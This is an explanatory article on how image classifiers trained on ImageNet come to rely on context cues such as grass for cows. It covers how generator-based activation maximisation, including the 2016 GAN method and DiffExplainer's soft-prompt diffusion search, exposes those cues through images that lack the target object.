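# Generated images without the target class as a test for dataset bias in image classifiers

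## How a classifier can recognise an object that is not there

An image classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that picks one label for a picture from a fixed list. Engineers adjust the network's internal numbers, called weights, until it gives the right labels for a large set of labelled photographs, without ever specifying what a cow or a bee looks like. Cows in photographs usually stand on grass and bees usually sit on flowers, so the grass and flowers help the network choose the right label, and it may end up labelling an empty meadow "cow".

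One way to find out whether this has happened is to generate pictures that raise the classifier's score for a chosen label, the target class, and then look for the object in them. In *DiffExplainer*, Pennisi, Bellitto and colleagues (2024) obtained pictures for "dog sled" without a sled and for "bee" without a bee. A picture without the target class's object, called a class-absent image, counts as evidence only if the classifier still assigns it to the target class. How strong that evidence is depends on how the classifier arrives at its label.

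### From features to probabilities

The network processes a picture in layers. Its last layer but one puts out a list of numbers, the features, each of which rises with some visual pattern: a muzzle, perhaps, or a texture of grass blades. Training settles which patterns these are. The network that Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, examined has 2,048 of them. For each class, the final layer multiplies every feature by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant, the bias:

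S(k) = w(k,1)·φ(1) + w(k,2)·φ(2) + … + w(k,D)·φ(D) + b(k)

Here S(k) is the score of class k, the φ are the D features, the w are the weights and b is the bias. Nothing in this sum marks a feature as part of the object. If the grass and muzzle features are equally strong in a picture and have the same weight, they add the same amount to the cow score.

A formula called the softmax then turns scores into probabilities. It takes the exponential of each score and divides by the total over all classes:

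P(k) = exp S(k) / (exp S(1) + exp S(2) + … + exp S(K))

The K probabilities sum to one, so a classifier without a "none of these" class must divide all its confidence among the labels it has. The probability of a class depends on how far its score exceeds the scores of the other classes. For example, a toy classifier might know only cows, camels and boats. If camel and boat both score 0 for a picture, a cow score of 12 gives a cow probability of 99.999%, and a cow score of 6 still gives 99.5%, so the picture can lose half the evidence for a cow with hardly any loss of confidence.

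### What ImageNet contains

Much of the work on this problem uses classifiers trained on ImageNet. The full collection held 14,197,122 images under 21,841 concepts in August 2014, according to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014). The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) points out, however, that "a model trained on ImageNet" typically means one trained on the smaller 2012 benchmark, which has 1,000 classes and 1,281,167 training, 50,000 validation and 100,000 test images.

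To fill each class, the organisers queried Flickr and other search engines with the class name, its synonyms and translations into several languages. They then paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to confirm that the object was in the picture. This check did not control what surrounded the object. The organisers knew that a program could use the surroundings to help recognise the object. In 2011 they added a task in which a program must also draw a box around the object, to test whether it had learned the object's appearance "rather than its image context". Plain labelling remained the popular task, however, and Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, still call top-1 accuracy on ImageNet (the share of images whose highest-scoring label is correct) the most commonly reported figure in visual recognition.

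The labels contain more errors than the organisers believed. Russakovsky and colleagues checked 1,500 test images by hand and found five errors. Volkov and colleagues re-annotated the whole validation set and judged about 12% of the labels wrong. A third of the images show objects from several classes, and 3.8% show no object from any of the 1,000 classes.

### Why training rewards the grass

During training, an algorithm compares the network's probabilities with the correct label and shifts every weight in the direction that would make that label more probable. A feature that is stronger in cow photographs than in the others therefore tends to count more towards the label "cow", whether or not it is part of the animal. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes this as picking any feature that is enough to tell the classes apart in the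 given dataset, and adds that the usual training objective encourages a network to stop learning once it has a simple predictor.

One experiment trained a small network to classify drawings of stars and moons. In the training images, the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons in the other two corners. The network did very well on new images with the same arrangement. When the positions no longer matched the shapes, its accuracy fell to chance, because it had learned the corners instead of the shapes.

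*Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022) observes that a model trained in the standard way will associate an attribute with a class only if enough training images of that class contain it. Dataset-induced bias is the classifier's resulting reliance on things that appeared alongside the object in the training images.

For the class "cow", muzzle, horns and legs are core features because they belong to the object. Grass is a context cue because it often appears with cows but is not part of one. It becomes a spurious feature when the classifier treats it as evidence for "cow", and a harmful spurious feature when grass alone, with no cow in the picture, is enough to trigger the label. Neuhaus and colleagues require this last condition and test it with real photographs that show the cue without the object. Others use "spurious" more loosely. *Salient ImageNet* (2021) applies it to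 any attribute that tends to occur with the object without being part of it. *Core Risk Minimization* sorted five features for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes under this scheme and found 4,370 core and 630 spurious ones, with at least one spurious feature in 357 classes. As Neuhaus and colleagues object, it is unclear how many of the 630 would trigger a label on their own.

The photographs in the cow example come from *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018). A commercial tagging service labelled a cow in an alpine pasture "Cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For a cow on a beach, its top five labels were "No Person", "Water", "Beach", "Outdoors" and "Seashore". These photographs only illustrate the problem. To measure it, the researchers used images from camera traps, motion-triggered cameras that stay in one place, in the American Southwest. A network trained on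 images from ten locations misclassified 19% of the animal images from those locations and 41% of those from nine new ones. When the researchers trained and tested on images cropped to the animal, the errors fell to 8% and 20%. The error still more than doubled at new locations with most of the background removed, so background is probably not the whole explanation. Lighting also changes from site to site.

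### Object and cue, together and apart

A class-absent image shows the familiar surroundings without the animal, the reverse of what Beery and colleagues tested. Object and cue can each be present or absent, and classifiers that agree on one of the four combinations can disagree on the rest. The table continues the toy example, with the scores for camel and boat fixed at 0. The features "animal" and "grass" are either present (1) or absent (0). The figures are the probability of "cow"; 33% means the three labels are equally likely.

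| Classifier | Cow on grass | Grass, no cow | Cow, no grass | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the animal only (weight 6) | 99.5% | 33% | 99.5% | 33% |
| Uses grass only (weight 6) | 99.5% | 99.5% | 33% | 33% |
| Accepts either (weights 6 and 6) | 99.999% | 99.5% | 99.5% | 33% |
| Requires both (weights 6 and 6, bias −9) | 91% | 2% | 2% | under 0.01% |

Suppose a classifier labels an image of an empty meadow "cow" with 99.5% confidence. The grass was sufficient for that label, since the image contains no cow. Two kinds of classifier could give this result. One uses the grass and ignores the animal. The other accepts either as evidence of a cow, so it also gives 99.5% to a cow on a beach. Telling them apart requires an image of a cow without grass. A third kind of classifier requires both the animal and the grass, so it fails on the beach image, but a test with empty meadows would never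 expose its dependence on grass.

Testing sufficiency and testing necessity require different interventions. *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (2020) tests necessity by changing only the feature and checking whether the output changes. It tests sufficiency by holding the feature fixed while everything else varies. A single meadow image therefore shows only that the grass in that picture was enough to produce the classifier's output. A broader claim requires many meadow images with different skies, fences and light.

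*Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (2021) expresses sufficiency and necessity as rates. The probability of sufficiency is the share of pictures with the cue that receive the label, P(label | cue). The probability of necessity is the share of pictures with the label that contain the cue, P(cue | label). Both rates depend heavily on which pictures are used. If every cow in the collection stands on grass and every patch of grass has a cow on it, both rates for the cue "grass" and the label "cow" will be close to one, even for a classifier that uses only the animal.

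Ordinary test accuracy has the same weakness. Test photographs come from the same kind of search as the training photographs, so the object and the cue usually appear together. Most of them therefore fall in the column "cow on grass", where all four classifiers are right, and a harmful spurious feature may not lower accuracy at all. Geirhos and colleagues make the general point that when test images follow the same distribution as the training images, nobody can tell from the results which of several successful rules a network uses.

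ImageNet classifiers lose accuracy when the object is separated from the rest of the image. Volkov and colleagues cut the largest annotated object out of each validation image and classified the cut-out. The accuracy of four supervised models fell by 9 to 11 percentage points compared with full images. Across all 96,051 cut-outs it fell by 25 to 34 points, though many of those objects are tiny and would be hard to recognise in any case.

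### Searching for a picture

Photographing empty meadows is easy once somebody suspects the grass. With 1,000 classes, the difficulty is to know what to suspect. Activation maximisation starts from the classifier and searches for a picture that makes a chosen class score, or any other neuron's output, as high as possible. The search begins with a random or plain grey image. It computes the gradient, which gives for every pixel value the change in the score if that value rose slightly, then moves all the values a small step in the direction that raises the score, and repeats. The weights stay frozen; only the picture changes. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, write the objective as

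maximise over x: a(x) − R(x)

where x is the image, a(x) the score and R(x) a penalty for looking unlike a natural picture. An early version for ImageNet classes, by Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used a constant times the sum of the squared pixel values, which discourages extreme ones.

Researchers differ on which quantity a(x) the search should maximise. Simonyan and colleagues maximised the raw score, because a search can also raise the probability by lowering the scores of rival classes, and maximising the probability gave them poor pictures. But Nguyen and colleagues note in their survey that a picture that maximises the score for "hartebeest" may score even higher for "impala", a similar antelope. Whichever quantity the search maximises, a class-absent image must end up with a high probability for the target class.

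Without the penalty, the search usually returns something like television static. The survey reproduces one such image, which an ImageNet classifier labels "bell pepper", although a person would not. A colour image of 227 by 227 pixels has 154,587 values, and the search can set each one separately. Training shaped the network's response to photographs, which are a tiny fraction of all possible images. Outside that fraction, many small changes that mean nothing to the eye can each raise the score slightly and together produce a confident label.

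Images that fool a classifier can also be found without gradients. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) mutated images at random and kept those that the classifier labelled with higher confidence. This produced images that look like noise but were classified with at least 99% confidence for 45 ImageNet classes. When they switched to an encoding that favours regular patterns, the median confidence over all classes was 88%. They argue that the search only has to produce features that distinguish a class from the others, not the complete object. Their "starfish" image, for example, had the orange of a starfish and the blue of water.

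An image of static that the classifier confidently assigns to the target class is technically a class-absent image, but it doesn't show which cue in real photographs would have the same effect. The search therefore needs an image prior, which is anything that keeps it among realistic pictures. Smoothing helps somewhat. An adversarially robust classifier, trained further to resist small malicious pixel changes, helps more because maximising its outputs produces recognisable shapes. The search can also run over the inputs of a trained image generator instead of over pixels.

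Two kinds of image generator are relevant here. A generative adversarial network, or GAN, has a generator that turns a list of numbers, the latent code, into an image, and a second network that learns to distinguish these images from real ones. The two train against each other until the generator's images resemble the training photographs. A latent diffusion model, such as Stable Diffusion, starts from random noise in a compressed space, removes the noise step by step, guided by an encoded text prompt, and expands the result into a full image. The same prompt with different starting noise produces different images.

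A GAN or a diffusion model can replace the free pixels in the objective. If G is the generator and h its input, the search maximises a(G(h)), and the gradient runs back through G to h. This input is the latent code for a GAN and can be the prompt for a diffusion model. Pennisi and colleagues drop the separate penalty R and rely on the generator for realism.

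## Activation maximisation with a generator trained on ImageNet

In *Inceptionism*, a Google blog post from June 2015, Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) reported an early case of a context cue appearing in such a search. They searched for "banana" and other classes, using an image prior that required the images to resemble natural ones in simple statistics, such as the correlation between neighbouring pixels. The images for "dumbbell" contained dumbbells, but with muscular arms attached. They suggested that the network may never have been shown a dumbbell without an arm holding it.

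These images contain the dumbbell as well as the arm, so they don't show that the classifier would label an arm alone as a dumbbell. If arm and dumbbell each add to the score, the highest-scoring image contains both, just as the toy classifier that accepts either animal or grass gives its highest cow score to a cow on grass. The arms in the images do suggest that the classifier uses them to recognise dumbbells, since a rule about neighbouring pixels is very unlikely to have produced an arm. That inference is weaker when the image prior is a network trained on photographs.

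However, simple priors make small patches look natural but do little for the image as a whole. In their 2019 survey, Nguyen and colleagues describe images for "bell pepper" with several pieces of pepper scattered about. The classifier may have learned only the shiny green skin. Or it may have learned the whole pepper, and the search produced scattered pieces because it adjusts pixels one by one, which makes adding another patch of skin easier than assembling a complete vegetable.

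Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, replaced the simple priors with a trained image generator to find out what each neuron in a network had learned to detect. They compared this to the work of neuroscientists who had shown people many pictures and found a neuron that responded to the actress Halle Berry. A network can also be shown many photographs, but the results can be ambiguous. If a photograph of a lawn mower on grass activates a neuron, the neuron may be responding to the mower or to the grass. They argued that an image generated from scratch is more informative. Their image for the "lawn mower" neuron contained grass, which gives more confidence that the neuron has learned to respond to that context.

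### A generator that redraws photographs

Dosovitskiy and Brox (2016) introduced the generator in *Generating Images with Perceptual Similarity Metrics based on Deep Networks*. They trained it to reconstruct photographs from the output of one layer of CaffeNet, a classifier trained on the 2012 ImageNet benchmark. CaffeNet is a minor variant of AlexNet, which was a standard network at the time. The layer, called fc6, is the sixth of CaffeNet's eight and reduces a photograph to a code of 4,096 numbers.

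During training, the generator's weights change so as to reduce a weighted sum of three errors:

L = λ(img)·L(img) + λ(feat)·L(feat) + λ(adv)·L(adv)

L(img) is the squared difference between the pixels of the redrawn and original images. L(feat) is the squared difference between the features that a fixed network, here the first five layers of CaffeNet, extracts from the two images. L(adv), which comes from GAN training, is large when a second network, the discriminator, classifies the redrawn image as generated.

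Dosovitskiy and Brox removed these errors in turn to see what each contributed. With the pixel error alone, the images were blurred, because the code does not fix the exact position of every detail and the generator learned to average over the possibilities. Adding the discriminator made them sharp, but the objects no longer matched those in the original photograph, because any natural-looking picture that roughly fitted the blur could satisfy both errors. With the other two errors but no discriminator, the images were very noisy. All three errors together gave the best reconstructions.

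Unlike an ordinary GAN, which learns from random codes, this generator learned from codes derived from photographs in the ImageNet training set, which CaffeNet was also trained on. In the main experiments CaffeNet was also the classifier under study, so the classifier and generator shared training data and a set of features. The later criticism that the method's images mirror the training data is based on this overlap.

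### Searching through the code

The search maximises the raw score of the chosen class, less a small penalty on the code h:

maximise over h: a(G(h)) − λ‖h‖

where ‖h‖ is the length of the code as a vector and λ is 0.005. It begins with a random code. The gradient of the score passes back through the classifier to the image x = G(h), and from there through the generator to the code:

∂a/∂h = (∂a/∂x) · (∂x/∂h)

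The first factor describes how the score responds to each pixel, and using it alone to change the image produces static. The second describes how the pixels respond to each number in the code. Their product gives the change to the code that raises the score fastest. Each number in the code affects many pixels together, so the search cannot adjust single pixels to raise the score. The code has about one thirty-eighth as many values as the image. Both networks' weights stay frozen. DiffExplainer later ran the same kind of search with a diffusion model in place of this generator.

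This kind of search can still reach codes that no photograph would produce, and the generator was never trained on those. Nguyen and colleagues therefore passed the ImageNet validation photographs through the first six layers of CaffeNet and recorded the usual range of each of the 4,096 numbers in the code. During the search, they clipped each number between zero and three standard deviations. The lower limit is zero because the sixth layer, fc6, never outputs a negative number. Clipping improved the images substantially, though they call it a primitive constraint. It treats each number separately, so it permits combinations that no photograph would produce.

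They chose λ, the number of steps and the step size by random trial, keeping the settings that gave the best-looking images. They did not use the score to choose them, and they found no correlation between how strongly an image activated a neuron and how recognisable it was.

### What CaffeNet's classes looked like

The researchers first compared generators for codes from four of CaffeNet's layers. Codes from the third and fifth layers, where each number describes a small region of the picture, typically gave highly repeated fragments, while codes from the sixth and seventh gave coherent scenes. They attributed the repetition to searching over local features, which means adjusting each region without an overall plan, such as whether the picture should show one robin or four. The sixth layer gave the best images, and they used it from then on.

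The results included a single, centred table lamp with shade and base, a lipstick and a brambling, a kind of finch. To compare their images with those from earlier methods, the researchers used the classes that happened to appear in the older papers, and they also published 120 random examples. They judged their own images the most realistic so far but acknowledged that this was subjective. Animals came out less well, and many dog classes produced patches of fur instead of a dog on four legs.

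They concluded from the good images that CaffeNet retains the overall shape of objects right up to its output layer. But three of the five had suggested in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* that such networks often learn only the colours and textures that distinguish a class.

They also repeated the search while a network was still training. Early on, the images for "swimming trunks" seemed to show people against a blue ocean. By about 300,000 training steps, they had gradually changed to show the garment itself. This is the closest the paper comes to showing a class recognised by its surroundings, but the researchers presented it as an example of how features develop and didn't test it on photographs.

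### Classifier or generator?

If the generator produces tidy, well-lit objects whatever the classifier has learned, a tidy image of a lamp reveals little about the classifier. To test whether it does, the researchers trained three new CaffeNet networks on 2,000 classes each. The first 1,000 were the usual ImageNet classes, and the other 1,000 contained altered copies of the same photographs. The copies were cut into quarters and reassembled in random order for one network, had their colour channels swapped for another, and were blurred for the third. The researchers used the same generator throughout.

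For the ordinary classes, the search again produced coherent objects in natural colours. For the altered classes, it produced cut-up objects, false colours and washed-out detail respectively. The generator's training images had none of these features, but it still produced them when they increased the classifier's activation. This is good evidence that layout, colour and sharpness in the images depend on the classifier. The alterations did not change which things appear together in a photograph, so the experiment does not show whether the generator tends to add an object to its usual surroundings.

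A further experiment examined five classes, including "school bus" and "tabby cat", for which the search had produced untidy images instead of a typical view of the whole object. The researchers moved the typical photographs from each class into a separate new class and trained a network on the resulting 1,005 classes. The new classes produced whole buses with wheels and windows, and cats standing and facing the viewer. The old classes, now without those photographs, produced the same untidy images as before. The researchers concluded that a class produces untidy images when its photographs are varied. Typical views made up only 2% of the school bus photographs and 3% of the tabby cat photographs, compared with 31% for table lamps and 49% for bramblings. However, the percentages don't cleanly separate the five problem classes from the others. "Cup", one of the five, had 18%, and "joystick",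 which often came out well, had 19%.

To check whether the generator was reproducing training photographs, the researchers took a sample of generated images and looked up the nearest training photograph of the same class for each, first by pixels and then by the features in each of CaffeNet's eight layers. They found no sign of copying.

Finally, they kept the generator and replaced the classifier.

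| Classifier | Trained on | Images from the search |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | MIT Places: 2.5 million photographs, 205 kinds of scene | Clear |
| Heavily modified CaffeNet | UCF-101: 13,320 videos, 101 human actions | Recognisable but less sharp |
| GoogLeNet, 22 layers | ImageNet | Poorer than for CaffeNet |
| ResNet, 50 layers | ImageNet | Poorer still |

The MIT Places result shows that the generator was not limited to ImageNet classes. *Plug & Play Generative Networks* (Nguyen, Clune and colleagues, 2016), a follow-up by largely the same group, reports that it could draw ballrooms, jail cells and picnic areas when the classifier had learned those categories. The action classifier differed from CaffeNet in both design and training data, so either difference could explain its weaker images. GoogLeNet and ResNet were trained on the same data as CaffeNet, so their weaker images seem to result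 either from the difference in design or from the gradient deteriorating as it passes through so many layers. Poor images for a new classifier therefore don't necessarily mean that it has learned poor features.

Nguyen and colleagues also trained two networks on only 10% and 25% of the ImageNet photographs. Both networks labelled all their training images correctly, but only 20.2% and 31.5% of the validation images, against 57.4% for the fully trained network. The images generated from them were worse but still recognisable. The researchers took this to mean that the generator is not too closely tied to a well-trained classifier. It could also mean that the generator itself helps make the images recognisable.

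### What the method gained, and what remained doubtful

Readers in 2016 could easily see the improvement. The same kind of search that had produced static now produced recognisable pictures, without the hand-tuned rules of earlier methods. One referee called the paper the best they had reviewed in that round, according to the reports published by NeurIPS (2016), which accepted it.

Other referees were less sure what the pictures explain. One noted that how strongly an image activated a neuron did not correlate with how recognisable the image was, and asked why a recognisable image should then be a better guide to what the neuron does. The same referee added that a grasshopper's auditory neuron responds most to sounds that never occur in its habitat, so even a true maximum may reveal little about a neuron's everyday behaviour. Another asked what the method offered over picking the photographs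 that activate a neuron most.

In the follow-up paper, Nguyen and colleagues found that the 2016 images for a class closely resembled the training photographs with the highest scores. For "cardoon", a thistle-like plant, the search kept producing close-ups of a plant against a green background, even from different random starts, while the cardoon photographs varied far more. Adding a separately trained network to keep the code realistic did little to increase the variety. The images became more diverse when the researchers combined the generator with the network that had supplied its codes in training. At each step, the search generates an image from the current code, encodes that image and moves the current code slightly towards the new code.

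The online article *Feature Visualization* (2017) arranges image priors on a scale from no prior to photographs taken from the dataset. Weak priors avoid misleading correlations but produce images unlike anything the network meets in use, while strong priors produce realistic images in which things may appear together only because they do so in photographs. A trained generator is near the strong end, where it "may be unclear" what came from the classifier and what came from the prior. In their survey, Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge the same risk and cite the cut-up and recoloured images as evidence that their generator could at least draw unrealistic things.

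The survey also describes a case in which the generated images lacked the object. The researchers searched for images that would make a captioning model output "A bird is sitting on a branch", and got branches and trees without any birds. They then took a real photograph of a bird on a branch, which the model captioned correctly, and edited out the bird. The caption still mentioned a bird. The edited photograph did not come from the generator, so the error came from the captioning model, but the researchers could not tell whether it arose in the part that analyses the image or the part that writes the sentence.

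## DiffExplainer: dog sleds without sleds and bees without bees

DiffExplainer searches over the text prompt of a latent diffusion model, whereas the 2016 method searched over the input code of a generator trained on ImageNet photographs.

Pennisi and colleagues, most of them at the University of Catania, released the preprint in April 2024. The journal version appeared in *Computer Vision and Image Understanding* in 2025, with Isaak Kavasidis as a sixth author. The basic method seems to have stayed the same, since *DEXTER*, a follow-up by Carnemolla, Pennisi and others from largely the same group, cites the journal version and still describes a diffusion model guided by soft prompts.

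### From a prompt to a loss

A text-to-image model splits a prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector called an embedding for each one. DiffExplainer uses the text encoder of CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions. The encoder has a vocabulary of 49,408 tokens. Some positions in the prompt hold fixed tokens, including the markers for its beginning and end. At least one position holds a soft prompt, a vector that the search can change freely and that need not match the embedding of any token in the vocabulary. The shortest possible prompt is the two markers with one such vector between them.

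Each round of the search has five steps:

1. The text encoder τ turns the sequence of embeddings t into an encoding of the whole prompt.
2. The diffusion model ε turns random noise z into a compressed picture. At each denoising step, a mechanism called cross-attention feeds in the encoding.
3. The decoder D expands the result into a full image x.
4. The classifier computes P(c; x), the probability of the target class c for that image. The loss is −log P(c; x), known as the cross-entropy. It is zero at a probability of one and grows without limit as the probability approaches zero.
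5. The gradient of the loss passes back through the classifier, the decoder, the diffusion model and the text encoder to the learnable vector, which moves a small step in the direction that lowers the loss.

As before, all the weights stay frozen. The full objective is

minimise over t: E(z) [ −log P(c; x) ], where x = D(ε(z, τ(t)))

and E(z) is the average over all possible starting noises. To study a neuron inside the classifier instead of a class, the search maximises that neuron's average activation.

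### One prompt, many images

The picture depends on both the prompt and the starting noise, so a search that used one fixed noise could find a vector that works only for that noise. Pennisi and colleagues report that soft prompts do overfit in this way and can then no longer produce a variety of images, so they draw new noise at every step. The gradient from a random draw is right on average, so many small steps with new draws lower the average loss over all noises, even though nobody can compute that average exactly.

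Because of the logarithm, one failure can add more to the loss than many successes. If a prompt for "bee" produces ten images, nine with a bee probability of 99.5% and one with 1%, the nine successes together add 0.045 to the total loss and the one failure adds 4.6. To reach a low average loss, a prompt has to work for nearly every starting noise.

A good soft prompt can generate any number of images with different layouts, and the classifier can label each one. This partly answers the objection that a single picture of an empty meadow shows only that the grass in that picture was enough for the classifier to predict the target class. However, the images still share whatever the prompt determines. If they are all close-ups of pink flowers in sunlight, they provide no evidence about white flowers in the shade.

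Fresh noise also adds a lot of computation to the search, because every round needs a new image and backpropagation has to run through each denoising step that produced it. An ordinary diffusion model may need hundreds of steps. Pennisi and colleagues use a latent consistency model, which is trained to jump from a noisy state to nearly the end of the denoising process and needs fewer than ten. In a search of 1,000 rounds, for example, a model with 200 steps would run its network 200,000 times forwards and as many times backwards. A model with eight steps would run it 8,000 times in each direction.

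### When the cue is good enough

The objective does not penalise images for containing the object, so an image with both the cue and the object might score higher than one with the cue alone, as the dumbbells with arms suggested. Pennisi and colleagues nevertheless expect images for a spurious feature to lack the object, because such a feature is by definition enough for the classifier to assign the label.

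The loss helps explain why the search may stop at the cue. The 2016 method maximised the raw score, which keeps rising as evidence accumulates, whereas cross-entropy levels off once the probability is high. The toy classifier that accepts either an animal or grass as evidence of a cow shows the difference. The last column gives 1 − P, the rate at which the loss falls as the cow score rises.

| Image | Cow score | Probability of "cow" | Loss | Rate |
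|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 33% | 1.10 | 0.67 |
| Grass, no cow | 6 | 99.5% | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| Cow on grass | 12 | 99.999% | 0.00001 | 0.00001 |

Adding a cow to the meadow doubles the raw score but lowers the loss by only 0.005. By then the gradient towards a higher cow score is less than a hundredth of its initial size. A search with this loss can therefore end at an empty meadow even if the classifier also recognises cows well.

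Pennisi and colleagues also report, as a limitation, that the search's convergence is unstable and depends on the initial random seed. Some runs get stuck in a local minimum, where no small change to the prompt lowers the loss even though a better prompt exists, and these runs produce unclear images. The researchers do not say how often this happens.

Users can tell from an unclear image that something went wrong. But a run can also get stuck at a prompt that gives a clear picture of something loosely related to the class, with a mediocre class probability, and this could easily be mistaken for a discovered bias. The final loss helps to catch these cases because an average of 0.7, for instance, corresponds to a typical probability of only about 50%. Repeating the search from several seeds would also show whether the same cue recurs.

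### Dogs, flowers and a flag

Pennisi and colleagues first applied the method to CaffeNet, so that they could set their images beside those of three earlier methods, including the 2016 search. For three classes, the main object was missing:

| Target class | What the images showed |
|---|---|
| Dog sled | Dogs, snow and trees |
| Bee | Flowers |
| Flagpole | The US flag |

They concluded that CaffeNet recognises each class by these surroundings. The 2016 method still drew bees for "bee", which they attribute to its generator.

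The "dog sled" images combine dogs, snow and trees, so they don't show which of these cues CaffeNet needs. Dogs alone are probably not enough. ImageNet has many classes for dog breeds, and a picture of a husky should raise the score for "Siberian husky" at least as much as the score for "dog sled". Since the softmax compares all the classes, the search has to find features that distinguish a dog sled from a dog, and these may be snow and trees. Testing CaffeNet on separate pictures of dogs on a lawn and of a snowy forest without dogs would show whether either is enough.

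Another method, applied to another classifier, gives some support to the dog sled result. *Salient ImageNet* had people judge whether the five most important features for each class in an adversarially robust ResNet-50 were spurious. Carnemolla and colleagues point out that all five features for "dog sled" were judged spurious. The two classifiers differ in design but were trained on the same photographs, so a common cause in ImageNet is plausible.

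The flag is harder to interpret. It counts as a context cue because it is not part of the pole, but flagpoles are rarely photographed without a flag, and the two are nearly always in contact. The flag may be American because ImageNet's flagpole photographs show mostly American flags, or because the diffusion model tends to draw an American flag whenever a prompt calls for any flag. Its nationality would be a sign of dataset-induced bias only in the first case. Running CaffeNet on photographs of other flags would show whether nationality affects its classifications.

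For "ostrich", the image emphasised the bird's legs, while the 2016 method produced whole ostriches. Pennisi and colleagues take this as a sign that the classifier focuses on the legs. Legs are a core feature, so the image is not evidence that the classifier relies on context. At most, it shows that CaffeNet can recognise an ostrich from a part of it, which is often useful when something blocks the view.

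When discussing the four examples, Pennisi and colleagues do not give the probability that CaffeNet assigned to the images. The search was designed to make that probability high, but they report that it sometimes fails. If CaffeNet gave a picture of flowers a 95% probability of "bee", that would be strong evidence that flowers are enough to produce the label. At 15%, "bee" might still be the highest of 1,000 labels, but the evidence would be much weaker.

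The examples also cover only three of 1,000 classes, and Pennisi and colleagues do not explain how they chose them. The examples can show that CaffeNet sometimes responds to context alone, but not how often. They also reveal little about newer classifiers. CaffeNet was a natural choice for a comparison with work from 2015 and 2016, but a more accurate network might have learned more about the bees themselves.

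### Wood grain instead of a padlock

Other examples come from the robust ResNet-50. For "padlock", the search produced a pattern of wood with no padlock in it, probably because many padlocks in ImageNet hang on wooden doors and gates, though the image alone cannot confirm this. Wood is a less obvious cue for a padlock than flowers are for a bee, and someone listing possible cues by hand might well have missed it.

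The robust classifier makes this example more convincing, because with an ordinary network such as CaffeNet, a picture of wood could in principle get its padlock score from an invisible pattern of pixel changes instead of from the wood. The search method also makes such patterns unlikely. One short vector controls the whole image, and fresh noise rearranges the pixels at every step, so a pattern that depended on exact pixel values would not survive from one draw to the next.

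The images for some other classes did contain the object. Pennisi and colleagues show a row of these "unbiased" cases for the same ResNet-50 next to the padlock images. If the method always left the object out, we could learn nothing about the classifier from its images. But the same generator and loss produced the object for some classes and only its surroundings for others, so the difference must come at least partly from the classifier. The generator could also contribute if it draws some objects badly. A small padlock, with its shackle and keyhole, may be harder for it to draw than a plank.

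### Asking for a texture or a shape

The fixed part of the prompt can steer the search. If the prompt is "A texture of" followed by the learnable vector, the diffusion model generates surfaces, and the search optimizes the vector to find the surface to which the classifier gives the highest probability for the target class. "A shape of" does the same for outlines. Pennisi and colleagues use these prefixes to find the textures and shapes that most influence the classifier's decision for a class.

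The prefix "A texture of" favours images without a complete object, so a missing object is no longer informative. It was informative with a free prompt because the search could have drawn the object but ended up with something else. If the classifier still gives the texture a high probability, that texture is sufficient for the label.

A texture that is enough for a classifier to predict a class may or may not be a context cue. A classifier that recognises a leopard from a patch of spots is using a core feature, though a narrow one, because the fur is part of the animal. Wood grain that leads a classifier to predict "padlock" is a context cue, because the wood is not part of the padlock. A texture prompt can produce both kinds of image, so someone still has to decide whether the surface is part of the object.

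### From the soft prompt to words

The search runs in a space that also contains the embeddings of real words, so we should be able to see which words the learnable vector ends up near. Pennisi and colleagues report that when they maximised "bee", the embedding moved closer to "flower". They take this as a hint of bias in the dataset.

The drift towards "flower", together with the flower images, suggests that CaffeNet uses flowers as evidence for "bee". To show that the dataset is responsible, one would also have to check how many of ImageNet's bee photographs contain flowers. The drift may also have a simpler cause that doesn't involve CaffeNet. CLIP learned its embeddings from captions, which often mention bees and flowers together, so it may place the two words close to each other.

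A soft prompt near "flower" is still not a word. To get real words, Pennisi and colleagues also tried a hard prompt. The difficulty is that a gradient search needs small steps, and there is nothing halfway between "flower" and "sled" in a dictionary. Their solution gives every word i in the vocabulary an adjustable number l(i) and turns these numbers into weights with a formula called the Gumbel-softmax:

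o(i) = exp((l(i) + g(i)) / T) / Σ exp((l(j) + g(j)) / T)

The sum runs over all words j. The g are random numbers, redrawn each time so that the search covers different words. T is the temperature, and a low value puts almost all the weight on one word. If the vocabulary had only two words, "flower" with l = 3 and "sled" with l = 1, and we ignored the random numbers, "flower" would get 88% of the weight at T = 1 and 99.995% at T = 0.2. At a low temperature, multiplying the weights by the table of embeddings therefore gives almost exactly the embedding of a single word, and the gradient can still pass back to the numbers l.

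For "bee" on the robust ResNet-50, this returned "a picture of flower cluster". Pennisi and colleagues give only this one example and do not say which words were fixed in advance, though "a picture of" presumably was. The result agrees with the flower images generated for CaffeNet, a different classifier, using a soft prompt. But both runs used a diffusion model with a CLIP text encoder, so they are not fully independent.

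Anyone can type a hard prompt such as "flower cluster" into another image generator or a photo search and run the classifier on the results. A soft prompt works only with the text encoder it was made for, and a person has to describe the images it produces to learn what it encodes.

Such a description can lose a lot of information. Carnemolla and colleagues, who object that soft prompts are not transparent, compared ways of prompting a diffusion model for 30 ImageNet classes. They generated 100 images per class and counted how many activated the target class. In the 15 classes that mostly depend on spurious features, an average of 33 images did so with captions derived from DiffExplainer, against 43 with the plain class name. In the 15 classes with core features, the figures were 48 and 86. Results varied so widely between classes that the first difference could easily be due to chance, but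 the second is large. The test measured the captions, not the soft prompts themselves, so it shows that the captions lose information and doesn't contradict the original images.

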